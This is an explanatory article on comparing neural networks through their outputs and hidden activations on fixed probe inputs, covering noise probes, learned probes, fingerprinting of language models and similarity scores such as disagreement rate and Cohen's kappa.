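# Comparing neural networks by their responses to a fixed set of inputs: methods and limits

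## What it means to compare networks by their responses

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoded sentence, into another. Training sets the network's weights, the internal constants that determine its output for each input. One way to compare two networks is to give both the same fixed set of inputs, record how each responds, and compare the records. Researchers call the inputs probes and the whole collection the probe set. Each network's record can be kept whole or reduced to a few averages, and the resulting vector is the network's fingerprint.

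The method needs no access to the weights if it uses only outputs. This is a large part of its appeal, since many companies sell access to a language model's outputs without releasing its weights. The method's two main limits are that networks may differ on inputs nobody tried, and that networks with matching outputs may compute them through different internal steps.

Comparing weights directly can make identical networks look different, because many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Reordering the units inside a network, for instance, changes the list of weights without changing any output. Comparing responses avoids that problem, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes methods that gather them into a signature of fixed length. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) showed that networks with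 very different weights can have similar outputs. They trained a small image classifier from three random starting points. The networks' weights started far apart and moved further apart, while their outputs began nearly the same, followed almost the same path through early training, and separated only late.

### Layers, units and recorded responses

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a table of weights, a list of constants known as biases, and an activation function. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds its bias, and applies the activation function to the total. In a ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) that function is

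ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

so a total of 3 passes through unchanged and a total of −3 becomes 0. The results of one layer are the inputs of the next. Whatever the last layer produces is the network's output, and the value of a unit anywhere between input and output is a hidden activation.

Two small networks in Bollig's notes show why it can help to look at a network's responses. Both take two numbers and have three ReLU units. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is hard to tell from them what the network computes. Its responses to (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) are 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which suggests that it approximates the maximum. But for (−5, −5) it returns 0.07 instead of roughly −5, so anyone who had tried only positive numbers would have guessed the wrong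 rule.

It helps to arrange a network's responses to a larger probe set in a response matrix, a table with one row per probe. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds. The output matrix O has one column per output, or one per class for a classifier. The representation matrix R has one column per unit of a chosen layer, so each hidden layer has its own R. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) transposes the output matrix, so that each probe has a column. It uses the term final-layer probing for keeping only the outputs and hidden-layer probing for keeping the values of every layer.

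A summary statistic is a number or short vector computed from a response matrix, such as the mean of each column. The phrase "activation statistics" can refer to either the hidden-unit matrix or the output matrix, because people also call output values activations, so it is worth checking which one an author means. If two networks classify the same ten kinds of object, the third column means the same thing in both output matrices, but the third hidden unit of one network has no particular relation to the third hidden unit of the other.

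"Probe" can also mean a model rather than an input in a probe set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, uses the word for a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as part of speech, from hidden activations.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most cautious conclusion from matching outputs is that networks f and g agree on the probes tested. Checking this takes one comparison per probe and no further assumptions, but it rules out very little. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks agreement on a finite set of inputs as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms share the same outputs on any such set.

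A more useful claim is that the outputs are close under an input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs occur in the setting one cares about: scans from a particular hospital, perhaps, or questions from a particular group of users. Benjamin and colleagues measure this by the average squared distance between the outputs,

d²(f, g) = E[ |f(x) − g(x)|² ]

where x follows the input distribution, E stands for the average over that distribution, and |·| is the ordinary length of a vector. Nobody can run a network on every possible scan, so in practice one takes N probes p₁, …, p_N from the distribution and computes

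estimate of d²(f, g) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |f(pᵢ) − g(pᵢ)|²

with the sum running over all N probes. If the probes are independent draws from the distribution, this estimate is unbiased: it comes out too high on some draws and too low on others, and is right on average. *Stochastic Function Norm Regularization of Deep Networks* (2016) states the result for the squared size of a single network's output, and the same reasoning covers the difference f − g. The calculation needs no correct answers for the probes, which saves a good deal of money in fields like medical imaging, where labelling takes an expert.

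The number of probes need not be large. In the tests by Benjamin and colleagues, a few hundred examples usually gave an estimate within a few percent. However, this is an estimate of the average difference, which can be small even when the outputs differ greatly on a rare kind of input. The estimate also depends on the distribution the probes came from, so probes from another distribution measure the difference in a different setting.

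Klabunde and colleagues call this kind of comparison functional similarity. They define a functional similarity measure as one that takes the output matrices of two networks on the same inputs and returns a score. They also warn that a high score on one input set does not make two models similar in general, since the inputs may have been easy. A statement about functional similarity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an input distribution. Functional equivalence, which means identical outputs on every possible input, is a much stronger property.

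The most ambitious claim is that f and g perform the same internal computation. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about this kind of claim for computer models of the mind. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, trace the usual vocabulary to Zenon Pylyshyn, who called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think strong equivalence is too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a computer, and they propose an intermediate one. For two neural networks on similar hardware, it is at least sensible to ask whether they are strongly equivalent.

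Researchers can directly measure representational similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues define as similarity between the hidden activations of two networks on the same inputs. They must first decide which differences to ignore. Measures nearly always ignore the order of the units, since it is arbitrary, and some also ignore rotations or changes of scale. These differences can't be ignored in outputs, where each unit has a fixed meaning. A measure that ignored the order of the outputs could rate two classifiers as equivalent even if one were certain of "cat" wherever the other was certain of "dog". A high representational score does not show that two networks perform the same computation, because the measure compares only values at chosen layers, on chosen inputs, after discounting certain differences.

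Authors use the term "functional similarity" differently. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, applies it to both outputs and internal representations, so networks it calls functionally similar may not be functionally similar in the survey's sense.

Most of the inferences between these three claims hold in only one direction. Networks that perform the same computation have the same outputs on every input, so they agree on any probe set and their distance is zero under any distribution. The reverse inferences can fail. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite probe set can tell all ReLU networks apart, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function although one has a single hidden layer and the other has two.

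### A worked example

Two networks small enough to check by hand show how this plays out. Each takes one number and returns one number:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

g(x) = ReLU(x + 10) − 10

Network f has two hidden units. When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. When x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs the size of x, which the output layer negates to recover x. So f(x) = x for every x. Bollig's maximum network uses the same pair of units to carry one of its inputs through to the output. Network g has one hidden unit, which receives x + 10. When x is at least −10, the unit passes this on and the output layer subtracts 10, so g(x) = x. When x is below −10, the unit outputs 0 and g(x) stays at −10.

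The probe set is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. The table adds a sixth input that is not in it.

| Input | f, first unit | f, second unit | f, output | g, hidden unit | g, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Mean over the five probes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| −20 (not a probe) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 | −10 |

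The networks f and g have identical output matrices on the five probes, so every statistic computed from those matrices is also identical. Their hidden activations are very different. The two hidden units of f each have a mean activation of 0.6, while the single hidden unit of g has a mean of 10. A claim that the networks' "activation statistics" match would therefore be true only of the outputs.

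Some of the difference between the hidden responses is a superficial offset, and a measure that ignores offsets removes only that part. Subtracting the mean from g's hidden column leaves −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, so the value of 10 came only from the offset. But each of f's columns bends at zero, where one unit switches off and the other switches on. g's column is a straight line across these probes, so shifting or rescaling it can't produce that bend.

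At x = −20 the outputs also differ, −20 against −10, giving a squared difference of 100. How much this matters depends on the input distribution. If inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the average squared distance is exactly zero, and f and g are interchangeable for anyone who cares only about outputs, though they compute those outputs differently. If inputs are spread evenly between −20 and 20, a quarter of them fall below −10. The squared difference there averages 100/3, so the distance over the whole range is 100/12, or about 8.3, while the distance computed from the five probes in the table is zero.

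The estimate is wrong partly because the inputs were chosen so close together, but drawing them at random does not fully fix the problem. Five inputs drawn independently from the wider range all land above −10 about 24% of the time, and the estimate is then zero again. With a hundred inputs this almost never happens, but only because f and g differ over such a large region.

### Who makes such comparisons, and why

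*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term model fingerprinting for methods that verify a model's identity or provenance. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected fingerprints of 165 language models by repeatedly asking each one for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and recording how often each answer came up. One service with a proprietary brand name gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. This shows agreement only on a set of prompts, but it suggests a shared origin because different models usually gave clearly different answers, about ten times farther apart than two halves of the same model's answers.

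Others worry that a model may change while its name stays the same. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), this matters to developers whose applications might break, researchers who need to reproduce a result, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the company keeps serving it. A developer mainly needs the model's responses to stay close over the distribution of inputs that the application receives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses the same set of prompts for all services and through every update, so that records from before and after a change cover the same prompts.

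Responses can serve as coordinates for mapping many models at once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) maps language models by the probabilities they assign to a fixed collection of texts, and finds that the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families each occupy a coherent region.

Researchers who study training instead want to know whether networks that end up performing equally well have learned the same thing. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then went through identical further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points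 of each other. At that point the matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of predictions on the test images, and their hidden activations differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews research that found similar hidden representations in networks with different starting points, widths and architectures. Mutlu's 0.139 doesn't necessarily contradict those findings. It is 1 minus an average similarity score of about 0.86, and whether 0.86 counts as similar depends on what scores other pairs of networks get.

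## Choosing the probe inputs

A comparison can detect only differences that appear in the networks' responses to the probes. The networks f and g above had matching outputs on all five probes because no probe was below −10.

The best choice of probe inputs depends on the purpose of the comparison. Estimating how much two networks differ in everyday use requires inputs like the ones they normally receive. Unusual inputs may work better for recognising a copied network or telling a hundred known models apart, as long as related networks respond to them similarly and unrelated networks don't. Sometimes the person making the comparison has no data from the task, which leaves little choice of inputs.

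### Held-out task data

The obvious probes are held-out task data: examples that neither network was trained on, drawn from the same source as the training data. A random sample of them gives the unbiased estimate of the average output difference described earlier. Training examples are a worse choice because both networks may have fitted them closely and so agree on them more than on new inputs.

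Most held-out inputs are too easy to distinguish accurate classifiers. If two classifiers each get 99% of inputs right, they disagree on at most 2%, so a hundred random probes will contain, on average, at most two on which they disagree.

*DISCO* (2025) picks the inputs on which a collection of models makes the most diverse predictions. It records each model's outputs on those inputs and trains a random forest, a predictor built from many decision trees, to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole test set from these outputs. On ImageNet, a large photo classification test, estimates based on randomly chosen inputs were off by 0.86 percentage points on average. Using diverse inputs cut the error to 0.63 points and raised the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the models from 0.944 to 0.969.

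That is an improvement, but random sampling was already quite good. Inputs chosen because models disagree on them will also overstate how often models disagree in normal use. In *DISCO*, the random forest corrects for this by learning from other models how outputs on the selected inputs relate to accuracy on the full test. A plain average over the selected inputs has no such correction.

### Random noise

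Someone investigating a suspected theft may have two model files without knowing what either model does. In *Black Boxes, White Noise*, an early study of this problem, Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023) tested whether random noise could replace real data in such cases. They searched GitHub for saved models and downloaded 335,789 files, of which 102,602 loaded as neural networks. They kept the 56,355 that were classifiers.

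They then trained reference networks on five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), the same digits with the colours reversed, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), measurements of iris flowers, and sonar signals. For the ordinary digits, they trained both a simple network and a convolutional one. They compared each reference network with the collected classifiers that had the same number of classes and a compatible input shape, which made 1,037 comparisons for each similarity measure.

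They ran the collected classifiers on the real test data to determine which were functionally similar to the reference network. A classifier with over 65% accuracy on the reference network's task counted as similar, and one below 50% as dissimilar. They excluded the few in between, leaving 1,023 comparisons.

The similarity measures themselves used random probes and no real data. There were 20,000 probes with values between −1 and 1, though any number above 3,000 gave satisfactory results. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly the two networks rank the probes by the probability of a class. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted combinations of the two networks' outputs that correlate most strongly. Label overlap is the share of probes on which both networks predict the same label, and it needed a specially balanced set of random probes. Each measure could also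 return "uncertain" when the score fell between two thresholds.

| Measure | Similar, found | Similar, missed | Dissimilar, recognised | Dissimilar, called similar | Uncertain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 562 | 43 | 400 | 3 | 15 | 94% |
| CCA | 525 | 50 | 328 | 19 | 101 | 83% |
| Label overlap | 468 | 11 | 309 | 4 | 231 | 76% |

The accuracy figures count every uncertain case as a mistake. Label overlap's low accuracy comes almost entirely from the 231 cases it left uncertain. It gave a wrong answer only 15 times, compared with 46 for Spearman and 69 for CCA.

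Noise works surprisingly well, at least on this collection. But over a third of the comparisons (371) involved the iris task, where an input is four numbers. Twenty thousand random points cover a four-dimensional space far more thoroughly than the 784-dimensional space of digit images, so the iris task was probably a favourable case for noise.

Results were also less clear when Farmahinifarahani and Lopes picked a reference network from the collection itself. One such network predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. Seven of the 34 networks in the reference network's group had similar responses by Spearman correlation. Three of them also predicted customer losses, but the other four came from projects on recognising distress in people.

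### Why noise favours a few labels, and how BRINC balances it

A digit classifier that receives noise does not spread its predictions evenly over the ten digits. In one example, the network labelled far more noise images "5" than anything else, and hardly any "0" or "8". Farmahinifarahani and Lopes put this down to biases in the network, and a short calculation shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives 784 pixel values x₁, …, x₇₈₄, each drawn independently between −1 and 1. Its total is

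b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where the wᵢ are its weights and b is its bias. Each pixel is zero on average, so the total is b on average, whatever the weights are. From one noise image to the next it only scatters around that value.

The score of each class also varies across noise images around its own average. Training on digits does nothing to make these averages equal. If the score for "5" averages one unit higher than the score for "8", and the gap between them has a standard deviation of half a unit, then "5" scores higher than "8" on about 98% of noise images, assuming the gap is normally distributed.

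This does little harm to the correlation measures, which track how each probability changes from probe to probe, but it badly distorts label overlap. Suppose the reference network labels 60% of the probes "5" and almost none "8". A network that always answers "5" agrees with it 60% of the time, while one that always answers "8" almost never does, though both are equally useless. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes ran into this problem. With one of their digit classifiers as the reference, overlap on ordinary noise reached about 40% for both similar and dissimilar networks.

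Balancing the probes fixes the level of agreement that chance alone produces. Suppose the reference network assigns each of n labels to exactly 1/n of the probes. If another network uses label c with frequency q_c, and its labels have nothing to do with the reference network's, the expected overlap is

Σ_c (1/n) · q_c = 1/n

because the frequencies q_c add up to 1. Both useless networks now score 10% on a ten-class task.

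The BRINC algorithm (Balanced Random Inputs for Neural Classifiers) produces such probes. It starts from an all-zero input and a random one, and alters them until it has a few inputs for every label. It then repeatedly finds the rarest label in the collection so far, picks a random input to which the reference network assigns that label, and replaces 5% of the input's values with new random numbers. Such a small change makes the label more likely to stay the same.

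BRINC keeps the altered input only if the reference network assigns it the rare label and the output probabilities differ at least slightly from those of every input in the collection. The second condition stops the collection from filling with near-copies. The loop ends after 300 failures in a row or, with the suggested settings, 500 to 1,000 successes. BRINC runs the loop for three different ranges of random numbers.

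BRINC balances the probes only for the reference network, so swapping the two networks produces different probes and may change the score. Overlap also varied somewhat across ten new sets of BRINC probes, while the correlation measures hardly changed with different noise.

### The convolutional failure

Noise probes failed badly when the reference network was convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, whereas a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pixel. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes compared their convolutional digit classifier with 100 collected networks, only one of which was also convolutional. By the accuracy test, 41 of the 100 were functionally similar to it.

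CCA classified all 41 as dissimilar. Spearman correlation classified 38 as dissimilar and was inconclusive for the other 3. Label overlap classified 12 as similar and 5 as dissimilar, and was inconclusive for the other 24.

A smaller experiment with networks trained for the study gave the same result. Two convolutional networks recognised over 99% of MNIST test digits and a fully connected one recognised 98%, so the networks must agree on nearly all real digits. On noise, their scores on both correlation measures still fell in the dissimilar range.

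A likely reason is that training on digits determines how a network responds to digits, while its response to noise depends mostly on its architecture. Two fully connected networks with similar training may respond to noise in similar ways, while a convolutional network responds differently. The experiment measured functional similarity on noise, but the question was about similarity on digits. A high correlation on noise is therefore decent evidence that two networks do the same job, but a low one may only mean that their architectures differ.

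These 100 comparisons accounted for 38 of Spearman's 43 misses. Without them, its accuracy would have been about 98% instead of 94%. In a collection with more pairs of mixed architecture, its accuracy could be much lower than 94%.

### Synthetic images and inputs near a decision boundary

Structured synthetic images have edges and smooth patches, as photographs do and noise does not, and still require no data from the task. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, used "dead leaves" images, which consist of many overlapping random shapes, like leaves on the ground. These look nothing like real photographs, but as probes they worked about as well for predicting an image classifier's accuracy as images optimised directly for that purpose. The experiment doesn't show whether such images would also fix the comparison with a convolutional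 network.

Another option is to use inputs near a decision boundary, the border between inputs that a classifier labels differently. If two classifiers are nearly the same, this is where their labels will differ. For example, two classifiers might each take a number between 0 and 1, with one outputting "yes" above 0.50 and the other above 0.52. They disagree on 2% of evenly spread inputs, so 50 random probes miss the difference about 36% of the time. Between 0.45 and 0.55 they disagree on 20% of inputs, so 50 random probes from that range miss the difference only about once in 70,000 tries.

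One can find inputs near a decision boundary using only the network's predicted labels. One starts with an input that the network labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog", and blends them half and half. The blend's label differs from that of at least one original, so a boundary lies between the blend and that original. Repeating the step on that pair halves the gap again, and ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

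These probes are good for detecting a small difference, but they give a poor estimate of its size. In the example, the estimated disagreement rate is 20% when the true rate is 2%. Blends of two photographs may also be unlike any input the networks will receive in use, and probes near one network's boundary can miss boundaries that only the other network has.

### Learned probes and policy fingerprints

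The remaining option is to treat the probes as adjustable numbers and train them. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) did this in *Policy Evaluation Networks* for policies, which are networks that take in the state of an environment, such as the position and speed of a cart, and output a probability for each available action. To predict a policy's return (the total reward it collects over an episode) without running it in the environment, they needed a compact description of the policy.

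One experiment used Cart Pole, a simulated task in which a policy keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right.

1. Create 1,000 random policies, run each for 100 episodes, and record the returns.
2. Create 20 probing states filled with random noise.
3. Feed the probing states to each policy and join its action probabilities into one vector. With two actions, this fingerprint has 40 numbers.
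4. Feed the fingerprint to a second network, the predictor, which estimates how likely the policy is to achieve each range of returns.
5. Measure the error of the estimate, and adjust both the predictor's weights and the probing states to reduce it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other batches of policies.

Step 5 is where the probes learn. If φ stands for the probing states, w for the predictor's weights, ψ for the predictor and π(φ) for the fingerprint of policy π, training looks for the φ and w that minimise

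E[ KL( observed returns of π ‖ ψ(π(φ); w) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and E is the average over policies. Because a policy is a differentiable function, calculus gives the effect on the error of a tiny change in any coordinate of any probing state. Training moves every coordinate in the direction that lowers the error, exactly as it does with weights.

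If a policy is linear and returns a single number, the probe states play the same role as weights in the first layer of a predictor. Such a policy computes π(s) = θ·s, where θ is its list of weights, so its fingerprint is θ·s₁, …, θ·s_n. A predictor that took θ as input would compute the same kind of products in its first layer, with its own weights in place of the states. Consistent with this, Harb and colleagues found that fingerprints and raw weights worked about equally well for linear policies on Cart Pole.

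The fingerprint worked for multi-layer policies, where the raw weights failed. Harb and colleagues showed this by training the predictor only on policies with an average return of 30 or less, out of a possible 100. They then froze the predictor and the probing states, and changed the weights of five new random policies step by step to raise the predicted return. All five ended up near the best possible score. The 40 numbers must therefore have captured a good deal about how actions relate to success, well beyond the range of the training examples.

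### How few probing states can suffice

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, developed the method further and asked how many probing states it needs. For Swimmer, a simulated worm-like robot, they took three of the probing states from a trained predictor, looked up what a very good policy did in each, and trained a randomly initialized policy to copy only those three actions. The copy reached a return of 355, against 364 for the original. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, copying a good policy's actions in five states gave a return of 2,200, against 2,450 for the original.

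Three probes can't identify a policy, since some terrible policies must also take the same actions in those three states. The copy did well because a network trained on three points tends to behave smoothly elsewhere, which happens to suit Swimmer. Faccio and colleagues also picked the three states by hand from a set of five. Walker, a two-legged robot, needed at least 50 probing states for good results, and they settled on 200 as a sensible general number.

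Learned probes only sometimes look like real inputs. When Faccio and colleagues applied the method to digit classifiers, probes that started as noise gradually turned into recognisable digits, although training never used digits to shape them directly. But two of the five probes learned for the Hopper robot were states it cannot be in.

Fingerprints also work for networks that aren't policies. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2024) used them to describe a network that estimates the value of actions, so that a second network could take account of what the first had learned.

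Faccio and colleagues point out that different policies may need different probes, and suggest generating probes more dynamically. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* describes such a method for recurrent networks, which process sequences. Each probe depends on the responses so far, and for complex sequential tasks this can be exponentially more efficient than a fixed probe set. However, two networks may then receive different probes, in which case their response matrices no longer have a common set of rows to compare.

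### ProbeGen

Kahana and colleagues tested learned probes on four tasks that involve inferring something about an undocumented network. In two of the tasks, each network stores a single image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its brightness. The predictor has to identify the digit (MNIST) or type of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) in the image. In the other two, CIFAR10-GS and CIFAR10 Wild Park, each network is a small image classifier, and the predictor has to estimate its test accuracy. These estimates are scored by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the classifiers and about 0 for one no better than chance.

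They began with plain learned probes, training every pixel or coordinate of each probe directly alongside the predictor. As a check, they replaced these with random synthetic probes (random coordinates for the stored images, dead leaves images for the classifiers) and trained only the predictor. The learned probes were no better overall, and on Fashion-MNIST they were clearly worse. Accuracy there was 78.4% with 64 learned probes against 83.2% with 64 synthetic ones, and 80.8% against 85.6% with 128.

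Optimised probes did worse than randomly chosen ones, which Kahana and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The probes adapted to quirks of the networks in the training set and worked less well on new ones. On the stored digits, for example, the plain learned probes were widely scattered, and some were coordinates far outside the image, where the networks' behaviour is unpredictable.

Their remedy, ProbeGen, restricts what the probes can be. Instead of training each probe pᵢ directly, it trains a short code zᵢ for each and a generator G that all the probes share:

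pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

The generator is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions between them, so it can compute only what a single linear layer could. However, earlier theoretical work had found that training a stack step by step favours simpler solutions than training one layer, and ProbeGen relies on this effect. For image probes the layers are convolutional, so that neighbouring pixels are related. When Kahana and colleagues added activation functions, the probes overfitted more and the scores fell. Replacing the convolutional layers with fully connected ones also lowered the scores.

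The table compares ProbeGen with two methods that work from the weights. One computes simple statistics of each layer's weights and biases. The other, Neural Graphs, treats the network as a graph with one node per unit and can add probe responses to the graph.

| Method | MNIST, accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | CIFAR10-GS, τ | CIFAR10 Wild Park, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
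| Neural Graphs, no probes | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs, 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain learned probes, 128 | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

ProbeGen performed best on all four tasks, with about 30 to 1,000 times less computation than Neural Graphs. It also needed fewer probes than the plain method. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 84.4% with 32 probes, while the plain method scored 80.8% with 128. ProbeGen requires each output to mean the same thing in every network. ProbeLog, described in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, is more flexible because it makes a separate fingerprint for each output of a classifier.

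Like ProbeGen, HiddenProbe, which Sarangi and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns its probes, but it records the hidden activations of every layer along with the outputs. It beat ProbeGen on every task they tried, though often narrowly. The largest gain was in predicting the accuracy of classifiers for photographed house numbers, where τ rose from 0.873 to 0.957. HiddenProbe often needed only half as many probes for the same result, but it requires access to the network's internals.

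Sarangi and colleagues also proved that, for some networks, almost any probes will work in principle if there are enough of them. Suppose a family of networks has q adjustable weights and biases and uses smooth activation functions such as tanh. Then, for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, two networks in the family that give the same outputs on all the probes give the same outputs on every input. For a network with a million parameters, that means about two million probes. Practical methods use a few hundred at most, so the choice of probes matters a great deal.

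### Predicting one property is not measuring similarity

The distance between two fingerprints can be a poor general measure of similarity, even when the probes work well for prediction. An experiment by Kahana and colleagues shows why. They suspected that ProbeGen's accuracy predictions depended partly on how confident the classifier's answers were, so they trained a predictor only on the entropy of each response. Entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy-only predictor reached a τ of 0.877 on CIFAR10 Wild Park, not far below the 0.932 of full ProbeGen.

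So confidence alone can rank classifiers by accuracy fairly well. But entropy doesn't depend on which class a network is confident in, so it can't distinguish two networks that are equally certain of different classes.

Any probes trained to predict a chosen property can miss other differences between networks, because training rewards only information that helps predict that property. For example, if two classifiers are each 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 20% of inputs. A perfect predictor of accuracy would still return the same number for both, so training it does not favour probes that distinguish them.

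Faccio and colleagues found that training drove 84 coordinates of the probing states to almost exactly zero in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. These coordinates represent contact forces, which a bug in the simulator always set to zero. Leaving them out of the probes made sense because they had no effect on any policy's return. But two policies that differed only in how they reacted to contact forces would have had identical fingerprints, and that difference could matter a lot on a physical robot.

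The reverse can happen too, with better predictions and no change at all in the distances. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, studied networks that all started from the same pretrained model and then received further training on different image classes. Their method feeds learned probe vectors u to a single layer with weight matrix W. Instead of recording Wu, it subtracts the response of the original model's layer W₀ and records (W − W₀)u. Together with similar differences for products of the weight matrix with itself, this raised the accuracy of predicting which classes a network had trained on from 91.1% to 96.8% for one common architecture. Yet for any two networks and any fixed probe,

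(W₁ − W₀)u − (W₂ − W₀)u = W₁u − W₂u

so the subtraction leaves the distance between their fingerprints exactly as it was. It only makes the relevant differences easier for a predictor to learn.

*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) studies the related problem of telling which models were fine-tuned on particular data. It compares queries that carry a signal about that data, queries that are orthogonal to it, and queries drawn uniformly. The relative quality of the three sets stayed stable as the number of queries and the number of models changed. Two models can thus look far apart on one query set and close together on another of the same size.

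Task data or a broad mix of inputs is therefore usually a safer choice for measuring general similarity than probes trained to predict one property. Learned probes are better when the goal is to predict that property.

### Choosing questions for language models

The probes for a language model are texts, and words can't be adjusted slightly in a helpful direction as pixels can. One practical alternative is to write many candidate questions and select the best.

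*CAPTA* (2026), a method for identifying the language model behind an AI agent, starts from the principle that a good question has many reasonable answers. Asking for a colour of the rainbow allows seven answers, for example, while asking for a colour of a traffic light allows only three. Words such as "best" or "most" push models towards the same answer. In one example, a question worded this way led all four models tested to pick "lion", and a neutral version got more varied replies. *CAPTA* has language models write candidate questions, then ranks the questions by how little their generated answer options overlap.

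*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) measures how much selection helps, using 94 language models and questions they answer in one word, such as "Name a color". A greedy procedure starts with no questions and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability assigned to the correct model. To keep the test fair, Parikh selected questions using half of each model's answers and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

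| Number of questions, each asked twice | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 87.9% |
| 25 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

Selection helps most when only a few questions can be asked, and by 25 questions the advantage has shrunk to about four points. The selected set is also unstable. Only four of the first ten questions chosen were the same in both halves of the data: those asking for a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile. Many questions provide much the same information, so small chance differences in the answers determine which ones are selected.

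Parikh expects a smaller advantage for models outside the panel, since the selection is tuned to the 94 models in it. This is a milder form of the overfitting that hurt plain learned probes. Asking more questions is a simpler way to improve accuracy. Forty random questions, asked once each, identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

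## Turning outputs into a similarity score

A similarity score for two classifiers compares their output matrices on the same probes. Some scores use only whether each predicted label (the class with the highest probability) is correct, some use the label itself, and others use all the probabilities.

Comparing accuracies is not enough, since equally accurate classifiers may make different mistakes.

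### Disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the share of probes on which the networks predict different labels:

D(f, g) = (number of probes with different labels) / N

The agreement rate is the fraction of inputs on which networks f and g give the same answer. Computing it requires neither probabilities nor correct answers, so it works on a service that returns only its final answer. It suits practical questions, such as how many users would get a different answer if a company replaced f with g. But it doesn't measure confidence or show which network is right when they differ.

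The possible range of the disagreement rate D depends on the networks' accuracy. If their error rates are e_f and e_g, then D is at least |e_f − e_g| and at most e_f + e_g (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two classifiers with 10% error rates can disagree on at most 20% of probes, while two with 40% error rates can disagree on up to 80%. Klabunde and colleagues describe a normalised version that rescales D so that the minimum becomes 0 and the maximum 1. A disagreement rate of 10% then becomes 0.5 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second.

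### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, originally a measure of agreement between human raters, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the networks' answers were independent. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

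When the answers are labels, p_e depends on how often each network uses each label. Suppose two networks both call 95% of scans "healthy" and the rest "ill". If their answers were independent, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of scans. An observed agreement of 92% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.16. This correction is most useful when one class dominates.

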